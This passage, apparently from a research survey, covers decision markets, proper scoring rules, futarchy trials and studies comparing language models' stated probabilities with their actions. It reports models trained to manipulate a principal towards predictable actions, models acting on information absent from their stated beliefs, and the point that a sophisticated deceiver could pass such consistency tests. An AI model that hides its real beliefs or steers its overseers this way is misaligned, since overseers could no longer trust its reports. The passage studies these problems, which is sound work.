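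If the expert corrects only A's price, the manager still hires B, the market voids the bets on A, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A. The expert is then paid for correcting A's price from 60% to 70%, which is worth about 0.022 on average under the logarithmic rule, and loses nothing on the false price for B because the market voids those bets. An expert therefore prefers the action the market misjudged most, provided that the expert was the one who corrected it.

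Paying by results is hard to extend to groups. Several advisers with different information may recommend different actions, and nobody has settled how to pay them all when the principal can take only one of those actions.

### Taking every action with some probability

The solution that Chen and colleagues found is to choose at random, giving every action a positive probability. If the principal takes action $a$ with probability $d_a$ and sees outcome $o$, the forecaster's score is

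$$S = \frac{s_o(p_a)}{d_a},$$

where $p_a$ is the forecast for that action and $s$ is any strictly proper rule. On average the two probabilities cancel. An action with a 1% chance counts a hundredth as often but pays a hundred times as much, so the expected total is the same as if the principal took every action once and scored each forecast normally.

Suppose the principal takes the better-looking road with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. Honest forecasts for both roads have an expected total score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Understating the coastal road's forecast as 20% lowers that road's expected score to −0.916 and the total to −1.479. The forecaster can still send the principal inland 99% of the time this way, but no longer gains from it.

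Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if its decision rule always gives every action a positive probability. If two forecasters disagree only about what would follow from an action with zero probability, they expect the same payment from any given report, so the market can't make each of them strictly prefer reporting their own belief.

The guarantee covers a forecaster who considers only a single report. Someone who trades repeatedly may still bluff early to profit later from other people's mistakes. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used these weighted scores to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

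Small probabilities make the payments very large. Suppose one unit of score is worth a dollar, and a forecaster moves an action's chance of success from 50% to 88%:

| Probability that the principal takes the action | Forecaster's payment if it succeeds | Forecaster's payment if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | \$1.13 | −\$2.85 |
| 1% | \$57 | −\$143 |
| One in a million | \$565,000 | −\$1,427,000 |

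A success pays \$0.565 before weighting, so a principal with a \$100 budget would have to take this action at least 0.57% of the time to be sure of covering the weighted payment. If the minimum probabilities for all the actions add up to more than one, no decision rule fits the budget.

The principal must also be willing to follow the random draw, and Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds that when the principal chooses the decision rule, the rule that is best for the principal's welfare destroys the incentive for honesty. The problem is greatest for disastrous actions. If the principal would never take an action that is forecast to be disastrous, a forecaster can make any action look disastrous without risking a test, much like the pessimist facing an agent that doesn't explore.

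### Shares without refunds, and forecasts of a substitute

Most traders know how to buy shares but not how to state a full set of probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, therefore designed a decision market in which traders buy shares. Suppose the manager will hire developer A with probability 0.2. A share in "A finishes on time" costs 60 cents and pays \$5 if the manager hires A and the project is on time. If A, once hired, has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the share's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.6 × \$5, or 60 cents.

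Unlike an ordinary conditional bet, the share is not refunded if the manager hires B. In exchange, buyers cannot lose more than they paid. The market's creator takes on the risk instead, and could lose an unlimited amount because traders can buy any number of shares. Separate insurers could take over part of this risk.

Another option is to score forecasts against an outcome the decision can't affect. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains, and everyone can see whether it rained. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that a principal can then score a recommendation by how valuable it was given the actual weather, whether or not anyone followed it.

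Where no such outcome exists, the principal may be able to score forecasts against private evidence instead. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), forecasters predict the principal's evidence about each action. The principal can score them before acting, so it doesn't have to choose at random. In a simulation with two actions, the principal and each forecaster had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. After about five million rounds of training, the principal chose as well as an ideal reasoner with all the clues.

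If the principal has no evidence, one forecaster can stay out of the forecasting and act as an adviser, revealing a clue in return for a share of the profit. Alternatively, the principal can check two forecasters' clues against each other. Both methods fail if the participants collude. The resulting prices forecast a clue, so forecasters profit from their knowledge only to the extent that the clue reflects it. For example, if the principal's evidence about a road never reflects flooding, a forecaster gains nothing from knowing about the floods.

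### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution lets the principal take the best action every time, using a symmetric rule and no random draw. It needs at least two forecasters, and pays each one for being more accurate than the others. With $n$ forecasters, the score of forecaster $i$ after action $a$ and outcome $o$ is

$$S_i = s_o(p_{i,a}) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_o(p_{j,a}),$$

where $s$ is symmetric and strictly proper. The scores always add up to zero. A more predictable action raises everyone's accuracy equally, so nobody gains by steering the principal towards it. If the forecasters disagree about an action, the principal uses the most favourable forecast for it, then takes the action that looks best.

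The proof concerns equilibria, sets of reports that no forecaster can improve on alone. A forecaster who knows the true chances can expect at least zero by being honest, since no rival can forecast better. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone expects exactly zero. The remaining step is to show that any lie that changes the principal's choice gives some forecaster a chance to earn more.

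- Suppose both forecasters understate the coastal road at 20%, and the principal goes inland. If one switches to an honest 50%, the principal uses that figure and takes the coastal road. The switcher expects −0.693 + 0.916 = 0.223.
- Suppose both overstate the inland road at 60%, and the principal takes it. If one switches to an honest 25%, the other's 60% still sends the principal inland, and the switcher expects a gain of 0.253.

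The principal therefore takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all the forecasts for it are correct. With two forecasters, the principal can use the average forecast instead if the principal's preferences obey a standard axiom of expected utility theory. If one forecaster puts the coastal road at 20% and the other at 50%, the average is 35%, which still beats 25%. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may not outweigh the rest.

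Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. If a symmetric scoring rule can be quasi-strictly proper, with a suitable decision rule, for every consistent ranking of outcomes the principal might have, it must have the zero-sum form above, except for an optional added term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that training is unlikely to produce an incentive for honesty by accident, so designers have to build one in.

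Oesterheld pointed out, in comments on an earlier version of the proposal, that the rule favouring optimists prevents the pessimist's trick from the 5 and 10 problem. A trader who underrates an action can no longer keep the principal from testing it. Oesterheld also stressed that the principal must not subsidise the market by paying for improvements on a starting price. With a subsidy, forecasters would again prefer the actions that the starting price had misjudged, as the expert did in the hiring example.

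### How false the other forecasts can be

A forecaster gains nothing by lying about actions that aren't taken, but usually loses nothing either. Competition does rule out extreme lies. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of arriving on time by the inland road at 1% instead of the true 25%. A rival can claim 51%, which makes the principal go inland, and expect to win 0.46. The two forecasts are about equally far from the truth, but the logarithmic rule penalises a forecast of 1% very heavily if the principal does arrive on time, so it scores −1.159 on average, against −0.703 for the rival's. If the false forecast is 20%, the rival can expect to lose money by claiming 51%. In this example, any forecast for the inland road between about 8% and 50% can survive competition, so an overseer learns little from it about what the inland road would be like.

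A principal who wants better forecasts can choose at random among several actions. Unlike the market of Chen and colleagues, this scheme can exclude any action the principal would refuse to take if the truth were known. Under fairly mild conditions on the decision rule, forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest about every remaining action, and the principal never has to risk a catastrophe. But forecasters still have only a weak incentive to be honest about the excluded actions, which include those an overseer might most want to understand.

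Hudson found a rule that strictly rewards honesty about every action without requiring the principal to choose at random. If the forecasters disagree about any action, the principal takes one they disagree about. Otherwise, the principal takes the action with the best forecast. Any lie would create a disagreement and lead to a test, so in equilibrium nobody lies and the principal takes the best action. But with real forecasters, the slightest disagreement would make the principal's choice unrelated to what the principal wants.

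Oesterheld noted that forecasters also have little reason to think about unattractive actions. Someone choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud won't choose mud, so a forecaster needs to think about mud only enough to be sure that no rival could profit by recommending it.

### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested the idea on prediction models in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probability of each outcome. The principal had random preferences and was more likely to take actions with higher expected utility. Hudson let the training signal pass through the principal's choice, so training directly rewarded a model for steering the principal towards predictable actions.

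Ordinary training produced the model with the most accurate forecasts for the actions the principal took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. The process reinforced itself because the worse the model's forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by making sure nobody took it.

Hudson compared this with two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network gave two slightly different forecasts from the same model. In both, accuracy improved for the chosen actions and across all actions, and the principal's utility kept rising.

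A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more completely than ending the reward for it. Hudson suggests that when forecasts differ, the more accurate forecaster gains if the principal takes the disputed action, so the principal tests a wider range of actions.

These results support the scoring formula more than the claim that the principal can stop choosing at random. In the main experiments, the principal gave every action some probability of being chosen, so a false forecast about any action could already be tested. Hudson reports no major change when only actions of above-median utility could be chosen, but the principal was still choosing at random among several actions.

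### When one forecaster knows more

The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true chances. Without this assumption, forecasters can use the threat that rules out extreme lies to manipulate the principal. Suppose both forecasters know that the coastal road has a 50% chance, but one believes that the inland road has a 1% chance while the other knows that it has a 25% chance. If the better-informed forecaster claims 51% for the inland road, the principal takes that worse road and the forecaster expects to win 0.46, whereas honesty would earn nothing.

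Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and the experiment with slightly different forecasts didn't produce dishonesty. But the assumption is least realistic in a decision market, which exists largely because different people know different things.

Oesterheld suggested a simpler use of two forecasters. One recommends an action and earns a payment proportional to how well it turns out. The other forecasts the results of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. Both have reason to be honest even if they know different things, although this arrangement doesn't by itself combine their knowledge.

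The reply was that Hudson's method doesn't require the principal to write down a utility function for rewarding anyone. Oesterheld answered that the principal would only have to rate the outcome that occurred. Under Hudson's method, a person has to compare full forecasts for every action, and in realistic cases these are enormous. Forecasters would then have a reason to look for actions whose forecasts appeal to people, whether or not the actions are good. Defenders of Hudson's method thought it safer for a person to see the predicted consequences and choose than to leave the choice to a formula.

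Oesterheld accepted that the competition has one advantage, which is that it works for a principal who cares about the whole spread of possible outcomes in a way that expected utility can't capture. The simpler arrangement assumes a principal who maximises expected utility.

### Actions described too coarsely

Conditional forecasts are useful partly because a plain forecast can make itself wrong by changing what people do. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a large outbreak happens unless officials order social distancing, which they do only if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. A forecast above 50% is wrong because the outbreak doesn't happen, and one of 50% or less is wrong because it does. Conditional forecasts of 100% without distancing and 0% with it are both correct.

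This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' choice. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast cannot affect the outcome except through the choice of action. A vague description of an action gives the forecast another way to affect the outcome. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but doesn't specify the dishes. A forecaster can predict that the diner won't enjoy a certain restaurant, and the diner may then go there and order something cheap, so the forecast affects the meal through the choice of dish.

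The same could happen with "the car takes the coastal road", which doesn't specify the speed. A driver who reads that the car will probably be late may stop hurrying, which may make the forecast come true. Knowing the road and its price isn't enough to know how the driver will drive.

The remedy is to describe actions in more detail, but this can produce a very long list. Hudson shows that the principal can search the list by repeatedly halving it, each time asking for forecasts conditional on choosing from one half or the other. With 1,024 dishes, this takes ten comparisons. A forecaster can also predict which dish the diner will choose, so that the diner needs only one comparison, between that dish and all the rest. Hudson proves that competing forecasters have no reason to distort either kind of search, again assuming they know the true chances.

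Boeken and colleagues propose another scoring method for cases where the principal can observe several results under the same forecast. Instead of rewarding raw accuracy, the principal estimates how far the forecast $f$ was from the true frequency. If the event happened in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ trials of an action, the penalty is

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The subtracted term makes the expected penalty for an honest forecast zero, however predictable the event is. In the two-road example, the forecaster no longer gains by sending the principal inland. But the lie about the coastal road also has an expected penalty of zero, because the principal never takes that road.

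### Forecasters who care about the decision

All these schemes assume that forecasters care only about their scores. A café owner on the coastal road might accept a poor score in return for more traffic. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules that compensate experts with a direct interest in the decision for what they would lose by reporting honestly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* describes a similar conflict for AI agents that receive more autonomy when they report high confidence. Their reports affect both their accuracy scores and the rewards they can get from acting without approval.

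Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, study a group whose members forecast the effects of several projects and vote on them. The vote gives every project some chance of being chosen, and the payments for forecasts use the weights of Chen and colleagues, so nobody can raise their expected forecasting income by voting differently. Members can still misreport their forecasts to get the project they prefer. Monroe and Waggoner limit this by making the penalty for misreporting large compared with any one member's interest in the result. For two projects, they prove that the group's total welfare approaches the best possible as each member's interest becomes small compared with the total.

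## Organisations that bind themselves to market prices

A manager who uses market prices to decide which developers to hire can ignore those prices at any time. Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposed a system of government without that discretion, which he called futarchy. Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and a policy would take effect if conditional markets predicted that it would raise welfare.

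Some blockchain organisations use futarchy for some of their decisions, though no country is run this way. Their members own tokens, and a program controls their treasury, so the program can act on the market prices without an official's approval.

### One decision at MetaDAO

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has a token called META. One of its proposals was to build a website where joke cryptocurrencies could use futarchy. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains the trading with example prices. META costs \$1,000 on ordinary exchanges, \$1,100 in a market that counts only if the proposal passes, and \$900 in a market that counts only if it fails. The decision goes as follows:

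1. The proposer puts up money so that people can trade in both markets from the start.
2. A trader who likes the proposal deposits \$1,100 and receives 1,100 "pass dollars" and 1,100 "fail dollars". Only one of the two sets will be convertible back into real dollars. The trader swaps the pass dollars for one pass-META.
3. For three days, which Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* gives as the default, the program records the average price in each market, weighting each price by how long it lasted.
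4. The proposal passes if the pass average is far enough above the fail average. With a threshold of 3%, an average of \$1,100 against \$900 is easily enough.
5. The program carries out the instruction attached to the proposal, and the pass-META becomes an ordinary META. If the proposal had failed, the pass-META would have been worthless, but the trader would have exchanged the 1,100 fail dollars for \$1,100. This is the refund.

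The average protects the decision from a burst of buying at the end. If the pass price is \$1,000 for 70 hours and \$1,500 for the last two, the average is only \$1,014. The program also limits how fast the price it records can move.

Prices therefore determine the action by a rule that anyone can check. MetaDAO also avoids having to measure welfare, because the bets pay out in META. Traders profit if META is later worth more than they paid.

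### The statue that signals good times

The main theoretical objection is that a policy's conditional price can be high even if the policy does harm, because the organisation would adopt it only in good circumstances. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this argument in 2015, using an American presidential election as its example. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, so the market would favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

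*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* illustrates the objection with a proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, national welfare will be 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, and the statue would lower welfare by 2 points in either case. Suppose also that the country would build it with probability 80% in good times and 20% in bad times. If the country builds the statue, there is an 80% chance that times are good.

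| Decision | Chance of good times | Welfare in good times | Welfare in bad times | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 80% | 98 | 58 | 90 |
| Don't build | 20% | 100 | 60 | 68 |

The conditional prices favour building the statue by 22 points, although it makes everyone worse off. A trader who understands this still can't profit by betting against the statue. Welfare would average 78 if the country built the statue regardless of the economy, but a trader who sold the "build" contract at 78 would lose 12 points on average whenever the statue was built and the sale counted. The same bias can lead the country to reject a useful policy. A rescue package that added 2 points, but that the country would usually adopt in bad times, would look 22 points worse than doing nothing.

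These numbers make sense if a politician with private information about the economy decides, but they are harder to justify if the market does. If prices always favoured the statue, the country would build it in bad times too, and building it would no longer be a sign of prosperity. The essay answers that traders could create the link themselves through a shared belief that people build such statues only in good times. But its mathematical model assumes the link without deriving it from trading. If the closing prices already contain everything the traders know about the economy, they can't learn anything more from the decision.

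Traders could still go on wrongly believing that rejecting the statue would mean a slump, because that belief is never tested if the market keeps approving such statues, as in the 5 and 10 problem.

### Two coins

The blogger Dynomight gave an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) where the market does make the choice. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. After a week of trading, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price, pay \$1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other people discover that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

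Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market on the forecasting site Manifold and added a rule that everyone would learn the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B rose to 90%. The newsletter called the set-up contrived, because policies rarely come with exact odds and a set date for learning the truth. The early prices also did no harm, since everyone knew which coin was better by the close.

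Dynomight then proposed a version where the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and a 1-in-30 chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B, so either event is equally likely to come first. Suppose coin B has the higher price. In 100 such markets, about 50 close before the truth is known, and the organisers flip coin B in all of them. In the other 50, they flip it only if it is the heads coin, which happens 29.5 times. In total, they flip coin B 79.5 times and get 59 heads, so a contract is worth 59/79.5, or 74 cents.

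Whenever the market closes early, it picks the worse coin. The difference is only one percentage point here, but it can be larger. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would price it at 62 cents, still above coin A.

### What each side grants

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that both coin markets produce badly biased prices and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He had discussed the problem since 1999 as "decision selection bias". It arises when traders set a price, new information appears, and the decision then depends on that information. His solution is to avoid this order of events. In the second coin market, for example, the organisers could open a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait.

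In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommended that real organisations let the market decide directly, or let insiders trade on what they know. He also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that a small amount of randomness barely helps. In the statue example, deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would reduce the false advantage only from 22 points to 20.8.

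Dynomight grants that conditional markets are useful evidence if readers treat them as sceptically as any other correlation, and that designers can fix the flaw, though the fix has drawbacks. But changing the payment formula isn't enough, for much the same reason that Chen and colleagues gave for decision markets. If traders disagree only about what a policy would do in the cases where the market rejects it, they will bid the same amount under any formula. A commenter replied that an organisation only needs the best option to have the highest price, and that the market for the other option also affects the ranking.

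Another commenter, Nate Soares, argued that the market usually still ranks the coins correctly. Overbidding for coin B is safe only while somebody else will check the coin before it wins. A trader whose own purchase would push coin B into first place can't assume that anyone has checked, and should pay only what the coin is worth. Dynomight accepted only that a final bidder who knows they are last has reason to be honest, and worried that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid.

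MetaDAO averages prices over a window, so prices from the first day count towards a decision on the third. News on the second day therefore comes after some of the prices but before the decision, which is the order of events Hanson warns against. He recommends measuring prices over a short, announced period. But a shorter period makes the average cheaper to distort, so an organisation has to balance protection against late news with protection against manipulation.

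Evidence from ordinary companies is limited. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether possible car features would interest customers, and some bets depended on whether Ford tested the feature. Low and middling prices turned out to be far too high. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. This explanation fits, but Ford's managers used the prices only as advice, so the case can't show how traders behave when prices are binding.

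### Attempts to buy a decision

A rule that turns prices into payments gives people a reason to distort the prices. In one MetaDAO proposal, Ben Hawkins tried to buy \$50,000 worth of META below the market price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that he spent \$250,000 trying to move the markets in his favour, and the proposal still failed. Supporters of futarchy cite this as evidence that it resists manipulation, but it is one case, and what he stood to gain was small compared with the sum he spent.

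There may be cheaper ways to manipulate the result. A commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup* pointed out that an attacker can sometimes succeed by trading only in the fail market, where trades are cancelled if the proposal passes. Suppose META would be worth \$970 if a harmful proposal passed and \$1,000 if it failed. The attacker sells fail-META until its average price is \$940. The pass price is then 3.2% higher than the fail price, so the proposal passes and the market cancels those sales.

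Honest traders can counter the attack by buying fail-META at \$940. If they raise the price enough to defeat the proposal, they gain \$60 on each token and the attacker loses the same amount. If they don't, they get their money back, but they have tied it up for three days and now own tokens in an organisation that has adopted a harmful policy. Whether the attack works therefore depends on how much money these traders have and how quickly they notice it.

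MetaDAO's binding market also rejected a \$6 million sale of tokens to well-known venture capital firms after members complained that the discount was too large. According to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, Jon Charbonneau of the investment firm DBA agreed that the discount was too large, but also thought it had been a mistake to put exact terms to the market. Future sales might instead have the market approve a price range and the team finalise the deal within it.

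### Optimism's trial with play money

In 2025 Optimism, which runs a network of linked blockchains called the Superchain, compared a futarchy market with its usual committee, the Grants Council. Each picked five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens, and no project could receive more than one grant. The goal was to increase "total value locked", the value of the assets people had deposited in a project on the network. Forecasters used play money, and the most successful could win real tokens. The market's decision used average prices over the 24 hours to noon on 20 March, and Optimism measured the results on 12 June.

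Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market's five choices included two of the council's. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about \$32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point below the cutoff, accounted for most of the difference. The market's choices also included the worst performer of all the projects that either side selected.

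The forecasts were poor. The market forecast that its five projects would gain about \$239 million, and they gained about \$31 million. Rocket Pool, the project with the highest forecast, was predicted to gain \$59 million but stayed at zero, apparently because people were confused about which deposits counted. Optimism suggested several reasons for the inflated forecasts: traders used play money, so they lost no real money when they were wrong; the starting price may have influenced later ones; and projects had a motive to push up their own prices to win a grant.

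A commenter on the findings said the comparison was unfair to the council, whose members had received little more than a list of names, and that some members had left places on their ballots blank. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its normal process. The two sides differed on only three choices each, so the result would be weak evidence even without this dispute.

A grant-giver needs to know how much growth a grant would cause, but forecasters estimated only how much each project would grow if it received one. A project expected to gain \$50 million with or without a grant would therefore rank above one expected to gain \$40 million with a grant and nothing without it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for each project's earlier growth.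 In the market's ranking, less than 0.1% separated the fifth project, which received a grant, from the sixth, which did not.

### A second trial, with real money

In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, used market prices to decide which of four lending projects would receive a \$100,000 grant. Traders forecast each project's deposits in two markets, one assuming it received the grant and one assuming it did not. The foundation gave the grant to the project with the largest gap between the two prices. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than \$70,000 over five days, and that the winner, Morpho, averaged \$207 million in deposits over the following 30 days, 11.8% more than expected.

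This result tests only one of the two forecasts behind the decision. Morpho received the grant, so nobody saw what its deposits would have been without it, and the market cancelled the bets on that question. The gap between the two forecasts, which won Morpho the grant, could have been wrong even if the forecast for its funded deposits had been perfect. Anyone who wanted a project to win could also have widened its gap by pushing down the price in the no-grant market, at little risk if the project won, because those bets would be cancelled.

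### Choices the prices don't cover

In all these cases, a published rule connects the prices to the action, but people have already made other choices that limit which actions can follow from the prices. The first of these choices is what to propose. Optimism's growth team recommended the projects that could compete, so forecasters could not direct a grant to any other project. Spark, a platform that runs decision markets for small tokens, originally let only its own staff open a market. Spark's *Decentralizing Decision Markets on Idea Coins v1 Proposal* would let anyone who had held enough tokens for three days open one, but would allow only one market per token at a time, so rival ideas would have no price while that market ran.

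A different problem arises when anyone can submit proposals, because a proposer can push the pass price above the fail price without creating matching value for token holders. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to do this. The remedies need human reviewers to screen proposals, and some also need them to judge whether the terms were abusive. The paper concludes that a futarchy based on a token's price can't yet be both secure and fully automatic. When a reviewer blocks a proposal, outsiders have no price to read, and the reasons for blocking it may never be reflected in any market.

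Someone also has to choose the measure of success. Under Hanson's plan, voters would choose it through their representatives, independent agencies would measure it, and courts could strike down some changes to its definition. MetaDAO uses the price of its own token, which leaves out harm to people who don't own the token. A market that predicts the chosen measure perfectly can still lead to a policy that most people would reject, and its prices wouldn't show this.

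According to Alea Research, an organisation's team largely decides the length of the trading period, the price difference needed to pass, and the minimum amount of money in the markets. Under one version of MetaDAO's rules, an ordinary proposal needs a pass price 3% above the fail price, but a proposal sponsored by the team can pass with a price 3% below it. If META traded at \$1,000 in the fail market, the team's proposal could pass at \$970. The action would still follow from published prices, even though traders would have expected it to make the token less valuable.

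Many organisations also keep another way to decide. Jito and Drift, two projects that have used MetaDAO's markets, have also kept pages on a platform for ordinary token voting, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*. The Uniswap Foundation originally planned for its market to be advisory, with staff paying out the money by hand. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that the organisation must still decide whether to use a market for a particular issue and how to set it up. If its leaders send only uncontroversial questions to the market, they can follow every price and still control the decisions that matter most.

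Finally, traders may be able to change the outcome they bet on. Geer warned that future grant markets would need stronger protection against insider bias. Morpho spent its grant on rewards, in proportion to its most recent rewards campaign. A lending project that had bet on its own growth could add its own money to such rewards, attract enough deposits to win the bet, and stop paying once the measurement ended. Its forecast would have been accurate, but the organisation would have paid for deposits that were soon withdrawn.

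## AI systems whose stated probabilities can be compared with their actions

Most AI agents in use, including large language models (neural networks trained to continue text), have no internal traders or market prices. But anyone can ask a language model how likely an event is and then, in a separate conversation, give it a decision that depends on that event. Comparing the two answers measures the gap between the model's stated probability and its actions.

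A stated probability is backed by a weaker incentive for accuracy than a market price. A trader who keeps a price at a false level can lose money, but nothing penalises a model for stating one probability and acting on another unless its training happened to do so.

### Bets on the wrong side

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probabilities of events in 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models, all from 2024 or 2025. In a separate prompt, each model saw a market price for the same event and chose how much of its capital to bet, and on which side. One version of the prompt told it to maximise its expected winnings, and another told it to maximise the expected logarithm of its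 wealth. Under the logarithmic goal, the best stake, as a share of the bettor's capital, is

$$\frac{q-p}{1-p},$$

where $q$ is the bettor's probability for the side it backs and $p$ is the price of that side. A model with \$100 that puts an event at 70% when the market price is 60 cents should stake \$25.

Each model bet on the side its own forecast favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models usually bet against their forecasts. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' stakes were, on average, further from the best stake than a stake of zero would have been.

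The stronger models could do the arithmetic. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed perfect bets on a fair coin toss when the market price was wrong. Random variation doesn't explain much either, because each model mostly backed the same side under both goals. The models saw the market price only when they bet, so they might have moved their estimates towards it. That would explain smaller stakes but not a bet on the other side, because a forecast of 70% that moves towards a price of 60% is still above 60%.

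Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistency between models' confidence and their bets may come from poor methods of extracting that confidence. They asked each model for a number and, separately, read the probability the network gave to answering "true" rather than "false". With the second method, models whose probabilities matched real frequencies more closely tended to bet less consistently with those probabilities. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a model with accurate forecasts will act on them.

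### The right calculation, then a different button

A related gap appears when a model works out what to do immediately before acting. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, 50 presses on a set of buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use a standard rule that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less the button has been tried. The bonus makes the player explore, much as the forced tests did for the market agents.

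The model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it wrote that an untried button was worth testing but then pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues report that further training on the rewards narrowed the gap, and that an extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. This experiment compares actions with a calculation rather than a stated probability, but an overseer who read the calculation would have predicted the wrong button most of the time.

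### Information that shows up only in the action

When a model's actions don't match its stated probability, the most worrying explanation is that it acts on information it left out of that probability. In market-agent terms, its published credences would not fully reflect its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of heart disease. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 20 of the diagnosed patients and 10 of the cleared patients turn out to be ill, the diagnoses contain information that the 30% figure lacks. If an agent acts on its stated probability, its action should add no information about the patient once that probability is known. This holds whatever the agent's preferences are, so a model that is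 strongly averse to false alarms can still pass this test.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with little and with extensive reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on four medical tasks with 200 cases each. The models could also decline to make a diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action carried some extra information. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together:

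| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, extensive reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The stronger models' stated probabilities left out little that helped to predict the diagnosis. Heart disease was the worst task, with an average reduction of 16.3% across the models.

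Some of this extra information may come from noise rather than hidden knowledge. If a model's stated probability varies from one conversation to the next, its action is in effect a second measurement of the same unsteady belief, and two measurements give a better estimate than one. An overseer could reduce this noise by asking several times and averaging the answers. Deliberate concealment is a harder problem, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests.

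*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a model can hold a better estimate than it states. It compared the beliefs that models stated during games with beliefs inferred from inside the networks. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones did. This advantage didn't last, and by round 10 of the simplest games, the internal beliefs' agreement with Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial level.

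### Closer agreement in newer models

Results from 2026 models are more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model 1,500 cases, with 500 each from kidney-disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They presented each case with 16 different prompts, using three to ask how likely something was and thirteen to ask for a decision.

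They then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

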